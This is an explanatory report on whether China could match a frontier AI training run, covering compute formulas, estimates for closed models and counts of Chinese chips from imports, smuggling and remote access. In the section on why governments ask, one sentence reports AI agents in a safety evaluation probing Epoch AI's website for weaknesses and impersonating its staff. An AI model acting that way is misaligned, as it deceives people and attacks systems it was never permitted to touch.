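# Could a rival state match a frontier AI training run? Estimating chips, datacenters and idle capacity

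## What would it mean to match a frontier training run?

Frontier AI models are the most capable models of their time, and training one takes an enormous amount of calculation, called compute. Developers get it from tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips in datacenters that can draw as much power as a medium-sized city. Because chips and buildings are physical, an outsider can try to count them and estimate whether a given state could train such a model.

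China is the main case. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) searched public sources for large AI computing systems worldwide and found about 75% of the total performance in the United States and 15% in China, with countries such as Britain, Germany and Japan far behind. Their data covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity as of March 2025, so the shares are rough, but the ranking is almost certainly right.

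### Chips, training and inference

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters. Training a model and using it both consist mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and an AI chip is a processor that does thousands of these operations at once. Other AI chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend do the same kind of work. The arithmetic units sit idle unless data reaches them in time, so each chip has stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, this memory is the most expensive part of the chip and was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025.

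Training sets a model's parameters. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an immense body of text, and software adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. In post-training, which follows, the developer fine-tunes the model on chosen examples and uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards successful attempts. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests.

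Requests from a million users are separate small jobs that can go to chips in different cities, whereas pre-training is a single job too large for one chip. A model with 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about 810 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80. Engineers therefore split the model and the text across thousands of chips, which have to exchange results at every step over links fast enough to keep the processors from sitting idle. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes the limits on memory, communication and computation as so closely linked that easing one often makes another worse.

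To match a frontier run, a state would also need to turn its chips into a system that can keep training through frequent breakdowns. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites Meta's account of training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, a run that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or between eight and nine times a day.

### The basic formula

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is in FLOP per second. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out the formula that most estimators still use:

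training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training efficiency × time

A chip's peak speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes, because it works roughly twice as fast on numbers half as long. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, but that rate holds only with "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data. A footnote to an early datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) gives half that rate for ordinary work, about 989 trillion, so using the listed figure would double the estimate.

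Training efficiency, which engineers call model FLOP utilization, is the share of that peak that a run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, puts the typical range for large runs at 30–50%. Measured values vary more widely. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 558 trillion operations per second on each H100, or 56% of peak, in a small run on 128 chips. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of about 21% in pre-training on up to 512 older A100s, and 8% in a later stage.

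For one H100 at 40% efficiency over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the line reads:

1 × 989 trillion × 0.40 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.4e21 FLOP

The notation 3.4e21 means 3.4 × 10^21. Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 1e26 FLOP in training. A run of 1e26 FLOP would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or one H100 for about 8,000 years.

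The formula can also be rearranged to give the number of chips a country needs. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) does this for Brazil and Mexico, and estimates a little over 2,200 A100s for a 90-day run. The calculation assumes 55% efficiency throughout. If everything else stayed the same but efficiency were 21%, as *EngGPT2* reports for the same type of chip, the run would need about 5,800.

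Adding up different kinds of chip requires a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) defines it as a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100. The paper's estimate for Huawei's Ascend 910C is about 0.8 H100e. Huawei has published no 8-bit speed for the chip, so the estimate uses double its 16-bit speed.

A count in H100e is a fair first measure of how much arithmetic a country could do, but a poor one of how well its chips would work together, because it leaves out memory and the bandwidth between chips. Nvidia's H800, built for the Chinese market, counts as one full H100e because it matches the H100's arithmetic speed, even though it has roughly half the bandwidth between neighbouring chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year when memory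 and the links between chips are taken into account, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times.

### Three things that "matching" can mean

Someone who says China could match an American model may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The narrowest claim is that a rival could repeat one final training run, the computation that produces the released model, without the experiments and failures before it. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the compute used in this final run as the common measure of a model's compute. Testing the claim requires estimates of the run's size and of the largest group of chips the rival could link together for a few months.

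Post-training is part of the final run and is easy to leave out, but it has become a large computation in its own right. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail for a rough comparison. Pre-training compute is commonly estimated as six times the active parameters times the tokens, which gives about 3.3e24 FLOP for Beam. On the assumptions above, that is 98,000 chip-days on H100s. Beam's reinforcement learning then used 10,500 of Nvidia's faster GB300 chips for four weeks, or 294,000 chip-days. Much of that time goes into generating text, which uses a chip's arithmetic capacity inefficiently, so a modest FLOP total can still require a lot of hardware.

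Sustaining the whole development programme is much harder. Development compute includes every experiment and every abandoned run, and a developer has to keep paying for it year after year. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites estimates by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute falls from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while post-training's share rises from about 5% to 55%. If these estimates are roughly right, a rival with just enough chips for the pre-training would have about a fourteenth of the compute the two companies use together.

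The spending a rival would have to match is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. An estimate for this claim therefore has to cover a country's total supply of chips over several years, including those that serve customers. Links between sites matter less than for a single run, because many experiments fit on smaller groups of chips.

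Matching a frontier run could also mean producing an equally capable model by any route. Epoch AI finds that benchmark scores follow compute fairly predictably within a family of models, but less so between developers whose data and methods differ. A rival with better methods could therefore need less compute. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on H800s and published engineering changes that made up for some of the chips' limitations. A rival could also skip part of the work by training on the outputs of a stronger model, which is called distillation. Poor data or a shortage of experienced engineers would increase the compute it needed. Judging whether a rival could match a model's capability therefore requires tests of the models themselves and an estimate of how much compute better methods save, as well as a count of chips.

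A state might match a single training run by diverting chips from all other uses for a few months, then fall behind again when the next model appears. Or it might produce a model nearly as good as the American one without matching the run.

### Why governments ask

The United States tries to slow rivals' AI progress by restricting their access to chips. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted sales of high-performance AI chips to China. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes how Nvidia then released the A800 and H800, designed to fall just outside the rule's performance-based definition of a controlled chip, and how a 2023 revision banned those as well. According to Epoch AI, Washington extended the controls to the weaker H20 in April 2025 and partly loosened them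 later that year. Each of these decisions depends on how much more China could train with the chips that a given rule lets through.

The Commerce Department's stated reasons for restricting chip exports in 2022 were largely military, including weapons design and faster planning and logistics. Cyber operations are another obvious use. In October 2026, during an outside firm's safety evaluation, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data. An army or intelligence service that wants thousands of copies of a model working around the clock for such purposes permanently needs chips for inference, in addition to those used for training.

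A newer reason is the debate over slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 for pacing frontier AI development but said, in a line Qian quotes, that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead that US companies have". On this view, the size of the lead determines how long the United States could hold back without being overtaken. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She suspects that there isn't one, and that "get ahead first" will become a standing argument against any regulation. She thinks a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds China back, and that its plentiful electricity and engineers cannot make up for it soon.

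If she is right about the constraint, a chip estimate is the most useful single number in that debate. But converting a chip shortage into a lead in months requires further assumptions about how fast the rival's supply grows and how much it can do with fewer chips.

### From the size of the run to the chips that can be used

The first step is to estimate how much computation the training run used. Developers of frontier models seldom publish this figure, so it often has to be estimated from outside. Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend in either direction by a factor of 3 when the main details are known and by a factor of 31 when almost everything is inferred. Dividing the total computation by the speed of each chip, the efficiency with which the chips are used and the length of the run gives the number of chips needed.

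The other side of the comparison is the number of chips the rival could put to work. That is a product as well:

usable chips = chips acquired × share installed and working × share the owners could free × share that can join one job

Sales records cover only the first term, and only part of it. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute assigns chips to owners, estimates smuggled chips separately from official sales and leaves out what Chinese companies rent abroad. After Nvidia books a sale, it also takes weeks or months to get a cluster running, according to the same document. CoreWeave, a large American firm that rents out AI chips, indicated in early 2025 that about three months passed before new chips earned any money.

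The next term is chips that work but are already in use. A state could order their owners to stop serving customers, at a cost, and some chips would be easier to commandeer than others. The last term is where the chips are and how they are connected. Pilz and colleagues count only systems on a single campus as AI supercomputers, and they warn that even these systems' theoretical performance does not necessarily make them useful for large-scale training. Chips scattered across a hundred small sites are even less suited to it.

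Because the terms are multiplied together, moderate uncertainty about each produces large uncertainty about the result. For illustration, if each of the three shares is 70%, about a third of the acquired chips remain, while at 50% each, an eighth remain.

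## How much compute does a frontier model take when its developer does not say?

Meta published the numbers needed to calculate Llama 3.1's training compute with one line of arithmetic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish almost no such numbers for their best models, so outsiders estimate the training compute in one of four ways, depending on which facts are public. These estimates vary widely in quality.

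### Parameters, tokens, chips and days

If a developer gives the size of the model and of its training text, pre-training compute follows from the rule of thumb already applied to Reflection AI's Beam:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token of training text. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.8e25 FLOP.

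Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are used for each token, and the formula should include only these active parameters. If a model has eight times as many total parameters as active ones, using the total overstates the compute eightfold. The companies with the strongest closed models rarely disclose the total parameter count, the active count or the amount of training text, so the method is mainly useful for models whose developers publish a technical report.

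The alternative is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, their efficiency and the length of the run. For GPT-4, the chip count comes from a leak. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites data analysed by SemiAnalysis that indicate OpenAI used around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so over 95 days the chips could have done at most 6.4e25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 2.1e25 FLOP, which implies an efficiency of 33%. If the leak is right, the estimate is accurate to within a factor of two, because the 30–50% efficiency typical of large runs gives a range of 1.9e25 to 3.2e25 FLOP.

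Chip counts for a single training run are rarely public. xAI is a partial exception, and Epoch AI based its figures for Grok-2 and Grok-3 on the training time, the hardware available and statements by xAI and Elon Musk. Even then, the number of chips in a building is only an upper limit on the number used in a run, because the owner may be running several jobs at once.

### Money and test scores

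A stated training cost can be used instead of a chip count. Dividing it by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, and the rest of the calculation is the same. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If that means $30 million, and an H100 costs $2 an hour, training took 15 million chip-hours, or about 2.1e25 FLOP at 40% efficiency. Epoch AI's estimate for the model is 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP, a ninefold range. The stated sum is vague, and it's often unclear whether such a figure covers failed attempts or whether the company pays close to the market price.

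The method works better for a whole company, because the press often reports a company's annual spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Anthropic's cloud spending at an annual rate of about $3.58 billion by the end of 2024. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, that pays for about 209,000 H100e running around the clock, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

For OpenAI, Epoch AI could compare its spending-based estimate with one based on the datacenter power capacity that the company disclosed. The two are close for the end of 2025, at 1.64 million H100e from spending and 1.74 million from power. A year earlier they were a third apart, at 506,000 and 384,000. Both estimates cover OpenAI's whole fleet and don't show how much of it was used for any one model.

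When neither the hardware nor the cost is public, compute has to be estimated from the model's performance. Epoch AI takes models of known compute and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute. It uses each curve to estimate the compute that corresponds to the closed model's score, then takes the median across benchmarks. Because training methods improve, newer models score higher with the same compute, so Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

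The paper tested its method by leaving out models of known size one at a time and estimating their compute from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5. The method estimated 2.6e25 FLOP for the largest Llama 3 model, which actually took 3.8e25. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was too high by a factor of 4.6.

Estimates based on a model's scores are therefore too high for an efficient developer, which is a problem when the aim is to find out how much compute a rival would need. They are too low for a large run that goes badly. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 to widespread disappointment, may be an example. Epoch AI's figure of 6.4e25 FLOP is based on the model's scores. That figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's note on another model, which groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as "next-generation", because Epoch AI puts Grok-3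 at seven times as much compute.

Epoch AI doesn't use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because the extra compute these models use while answering may change the relationship between scores and training compute. This excludes many current frontier models from the method.

### From GPT-4 to Grok 4

The table gives Epoch AI's compute estimates for some of the largest models of their time, with its confidence label for each except Grok 4. The Grok 4 figure comes from a later summary of Epoch AI's findings, which has no confidence labels and lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

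| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | Low precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | High precision |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4e25 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5e26 | Speculative |
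| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5e26 | None |

In mid-2025 Epoch AI's full list had 33 models that it believed were trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. Nine had the high-precision label, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight had no numerical estimate, and Epoch AI judged that they were above the threshold from how well they performed and how much hardware their developers had.

The table's figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5e26 FLOP, rests on little evidence. Epoch AI starts from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it thinks took 1e25 to 4e25 FLOP, an estimate based largely on benchmark scores. Opus 4 is a larger model, so it must have taken more, probably between 5e25 and 2e26 FLOP. The table's figure is towards the top of that range. Even the range looks too narrow, given that Epoch AI elsewhere allows a factor of 31 in either direction for runs whose compute it has to infer almost entirely.

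The compute used in the largest known training run grew about 24-fold in the 28 months from GPT-4 to Grok 4, or a little under fourfold a year. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

### Why the series stops in 2025

Judging whether a rival could match today's models requires an estimate of the compute used in a 2026 training run, and there isn't a good one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges in a footnote that its data on closed frontier models is limited beyond early 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from September to November 2026 cover chip shipments, smuggling and benchmark scores, but include no estimate of the training compute of a closed model released that year. The developers don't appear to have given one either.

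One commentator on an online forum has guessed that training Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, took about 1.3e27 FLOP. The commentator reckons that a leading AI company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and could spare about 300 megawatts for pre-training, enough to run 200,000 H100s. Running those chips for three months at 40% efficiency, using 8-bit numbers, gives about 1.3e27 FLOP.

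A model with 1.3 trillion active parameters, trained on 160 trillion tokens, would take about the same amount of compute, and the commentator finds Anthropic's prices compatible with a model of that size. The reasoning is careful, but the 300 megawatts is an assumption. If the true figure were half that, the run would be half the size.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. By comparison, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in the whole of 2025, according to press accounts cited by Epoch AI.

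At $2 per H100-hour and 40% efficiency, $5.93 billion buys about 4.2e27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or twice that in 8-bit. A run of 1.3e27 FLOP would use between 15% and 31% of that compute. Anthropic probably did some of the training before January, and the price is a guess, so this check shows only that Anthropic could have afforded a run of the size the commentator gives. The check is equally consistent with a run half or twice as large.

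### The size of the run in chips

The table divides each of three run sizes by the compute one H100 delivers in 100 days, about 3.4e21 FLOP at 40% efficiency. It repeats the calculation for 30% and 50% efficiency.

| Run | FLOP | H100s at 30% | H100s at 40% | H100s at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, the largest known | 5e26 | 195,000 | 146,000 | 117,000 |
| One commentator's guess for Mythos 5 | 1.3e27 | 507,000 | 380,000 | 304,000 |
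| A hypothetical larger run | 5e27 | 1.95 million | 1.5 million | 1.2 million |

The last row is roughly the compute the largest training run would use at the end of 2026 if the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4. No known model corresponds to it.

All these figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. A developer that can train reliably with 8-bit numbers needs about half as many chips, which is why the commentator arrives at 1.3e27 with 200,000 H100s where the table has 380,000. A rival willing to wait 200 days also needs half as many chips, but its model arrives more than three months later. Developers have been training for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI.

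American companies could already do the smaller runs at a single site. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest datacenter in December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size each month, based on its 16-bit speed. That is at least 4.2e26 FLOP a month, so a run the size of Grok 4's would take about five weeks. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to complete over 225 GPT-4-size runs a month by the end of 2027. At that rate, even a run of 5e27 FLOP would take little more than a month.

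A developer that has enough chips may still be unwilling to tie them up in one run. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated for Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them and probably more. He said that giving up half the fleet for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", because the company also needs chips to serve its users and run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2025. The 380,000 in the table would have been 22% of them.

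### Experiments and failed runs

The final training run is a small part of a developer's spending on research compute. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute budget in 2024, and the shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released.

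OpenAI's figure comes from an earlier estimate that final runs accounted for about $500 million out of $5 billion. The Chinese companies disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu compared these sums with the cost of training the models each company released, allowing a quarter's delay between paying for compute and releasing a model. To convert a model's FLOP into dollars, they assumed that Nvidia's H800 chips ran at 15–35% efficiency in pre-training and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They drew values from those ranges 50,000 times to measure the uncertainty.

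MiniMax's share depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, the share drops to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the research total still includes what MiniMax spent on developing Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosure covers the computing it bought from others but not its own hardware, so its true share is probably a little below 12.3%.

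The shares also measure spending, not FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs would probably make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending. These caveats don't overturn the main result that three very different companies each spent several times more on working out what to train than on the final training runs.

If a final training run used 146,000 H100s for 100 days, the whole research effort would keep between 177,000 and 417,000 H100s busy all year. The lower number uses MiniMax's share of compute spent on final runs, and the higher one uses OpenAI's. These shares cover every model a company released in the period, so a single flagship would account for a smaller share, and the research effort around it could be even larger.

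A follower might need less compute, because it can read what others have published and skip experiments that are known to fail. If so, it should put a larger share of its budget into final training runs than a leader does. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

### Post-training and the idea of one run

For about 18 months, OpenAI used the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. SemiAnalysis attributes the gains over that period to post-training alone. That makes it hard to say which run a rival would have to match. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts a pre-trained model and the versions built on it as one, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are a single entry. GPT-4o and GPT-5 would share an estimate of 3.8e25 FLOP under that rule. A rival that used 3.8e25 FLOP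 for pre-training might have a model like GPT-4o, but would still need more than a year of reinforcement learning to reach GPT-5.

At the start of this period, spending on reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, was generally small compared with spending on pre-training, according to an earlier SemiAnalysis article. In the firm's later estimate, pre-training shrinks to 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, and post-training grows to 55%. Qian cites this estimate without the method behind it.

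Other figures give the estimate some support. In the estimate, pre-training and post-training together come to 62% in late 2026, while Tom's Hardware puts training, research and internal use at 66% or more of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026. For early 2024, the estimate's combined share for pre-training and post-training is 72%. Epoch AI says OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, and OpenAI's $5 billion of research compute was about 74% of that.

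But final runs took only about $500 million of that, or 7%, so the 67% that SemiAnalysis assigns to pre-training in early 2024 must include many experiments as well as final runs. The same is presumably true of the 55%. Both figures are shares of a company's whole effort, so we can't infer the size of one model's post-training from them.

Pre-training's share of compute can also fall while the runs themselves grow, because total compute has grown so fast. OpenAI had the equivalent of around 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, and Epoch AI thinks another fourfold increase in 2026 is likely, which would bring the total to nearly 7 million. If the combined shares held for OpenAI alone, pre-training would have occupied about 67,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 and would occupy about 480,000 after the 2026 increase. A rival would still need a large amount of compute to match the pre-training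 run, and probably more than before.

Developers now do more training after pre-training, and FLOP totals don't show all of the increase, as with Beam. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu assume an efficiency of 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, against 15–35% for pre-training. Using the geometric midpoint of each range, a FLOP of reinforcement learning takes either 2.3 or 7 times as much chip time as a FLOP of pre-training. A rival with 380,000 H100s and 100 days could complete the pre-training run that the commentator guesses at, but it would have to keep a large part of those chips running for much longer to turn the result into something like the models on sale in 2026.

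## How many AI chips does China have?

China has the equivalent of far more than 380,000 H100s, though nobody outside the country knows exactly how many. The fullest public count, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), estimates each source of chips separately and adds them up to about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of chips | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
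|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

The last row is the largest and the least certain. Without it, about 1.8 million H100e remain, all of them inside China.

The low and high ends of the total interval are almost exactly the sums of the low and high ends of the four separate intervals. Adding them this way is right only if all four estimates are too low together or too high together. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and a rough calculation gives a narrower interval of 2.2 to 4.0 million. But ChinaTalk is confident only that its total is correct to within an order of magnitude, which is much looser than either interval. The count also doesn't subtract chips that have burned out.

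### Legal imports and the H200

Legal imports are the best-documented part of the count. Nvidia and AMD publish accounts, and for most of the period they sold China special models that went nowhere else. ChinaTalk takes its figures from Epoch AI's sales data:

| Nvidia chip | Sold to China | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
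| H800 | to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | to April 2025 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |

AMD's chips add about 22,000 H100e. The A100 figure is the least certain because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide, so China's share is an estimate.

China legally bought almost 2 million chips, but they amount to only 463,000 H100e because of the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the stricter rules of October 2023. The H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200 sold elsewhere, but its memory is very fast, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference. A million H20s could therefore serve many users while contributing little to a training run.

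The count leaves out the H200 because ChinaTalk could not confirm any orders. The H200 is an upgraded H100 and the best chip in Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters in December 2025 still relied mainly on Hopper chips, so legal sales of the H200 would give China hardware that American companies were using for frontier work at the time.

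Since January 2026, the US government has considered applications to sell the H200 to China. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, exporters must show that a sale won't leave American buyers short, Chinese customers must adopt compliance procedures, and the chips must undergo independent testing in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* adds that the H200 carries a 25% tariff.

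Beijing has been the bigger obstacle to H200 sales. The newsletter AI Central reports that Chinese customs officers were told to block H200s in the same month that Washington cleared them. Beijing also told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad, but the US terms required the chips to stay in China, so no shipment could satisfy both governments. In April, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. One forecaster had expected the H200 to make up about 60% of the compute China would acquire in 2026.

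The blockade is incomplete. Tom's Hardware mentions official exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and in December Hindustan Times reported that a large number of H200s were in Hong Kong, from where Beijing could gradually let them into the mainland. If Lutnick was right, those chips either arrived after April or came through buyers that Nvidia doesn't record as Chinese. The report gives no number, but every 100,000 H200s would add about 100,000 H100e, or more than a fifth of everything China has legally imported.

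ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own datacenters in Southeast Asia. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the Bureau of Industry and Security returned all of those applications without acting on them.

### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Estimates of chip smuggling have to start from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses these cases to make two estimates, one of chips that disappear from legal supply chains outside China and one of chips that are offered for sale inside it. The two estimates should roughly agree, since almost every smuggled chip goes through both stages.

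Epoch AI based its diversion estimate on public allegations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts that had clearly failed. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for almost 90% of the total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia found equipment for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100e.

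Epoch AI then adjusts the list in both directions. It subtracts about 20% for inaccurate reporting, and more where chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment, for example, explicitly mentions only $510 million of servers going to China, although it also says that most of the servers went there. Epoch AI uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for that case.

The larger adjustment is for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes the public cases make up about 25% of the true total. Its main text gives a 90% interval of 10–80% for this detection rate, but a note gives 10–60%.

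Nearly all of the uncertainty in the diversion estimate comes from the assumed detection rate. The estimate has a median of 530,000 H100e. At a detection rate of 25%, that corresponds to about 130,000 H100e from the public cases actually reaching China, a little under half of the total alleged. The same 130,000 would imply 1.3 million smuggled H100e at a detection rate of 10%, and about 160,000 at 80%. Those two results are close to the ends of the estimate's interval, 180,000 to 1.6 million.

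The 25% detection rate comes from research on other crimes. Authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud, and Epoch AI thinks chip smuggling resembles these more than it resembles drug smuggling, because catching a smuggler once also exposes the earlier shipments. This argument is sensible, but it isn't evidence about chips. Using one rate for the whole list also assumes that a $2.5 billion scheme is as likely to be detected as a sale of 200 chips. If large schemes are much easier to detect, the undetected ones are mostly small, and the true total is nearer the bottom of the range.

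The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. This method comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, which fits newspaper reports from that summer of more than 70 distributors and nearly 100 shops. It assumes each dealer sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year.

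The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips per dealer, or roughly 118,000 chips a year. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling without going through dealers. Epoch AI estimates that dealers handle 82% of smuggled chips, which raises the total for 2024 to about 144,000.

Fewer journalists counted dealers in 2025, so Epoch AI widens its range for the number of dealers to between 20 and 200. It also allows for much larger dealers between April and July, when the US had banned H20 sales to China and demand for smuggled chips was high. The Financial Times found that one company, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in those months. Across both years, the resale method gives an estimate of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

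Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion estimate, where the evidence is more specific. The result is 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater, because averaging narrows the interval too much unless the two estimates have independent errors. The errors aren't fully independent, since five of the cases appear on both lists and the $1 billion of smuggled chips that the Financial Times reported may include some of the Supermicro servers.

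### Do the smuggling estimates support each other?

Epoch AI set its results beside the two earlier ones. All figures are in H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets where there is one.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

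The medians are close, but the estimates share much of their evidence. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and built its 2025 simulation the same way. Epoch AI borrowed the number of dealers and the range of sales per dealer for its resale estimate. All three therefore depend on the same few newspaper investigations from 2024, and if those reporters met an unrepresentative set of dealers, all three are wrong in the same direction. Only the diversion estimate uses a different method.

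Much of the difference between the medians comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI estimates only 23% more smuggled chips than ChinaTalk for the two years, but 47% more H100e, because it thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. A B200, the most popular Blackwell chip on the black market, counts as about 2.5 H100e. ChinaTalk also made a small error that narrowed the gap. It counted each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100e, although about a third of them were A100s in the original estimate.

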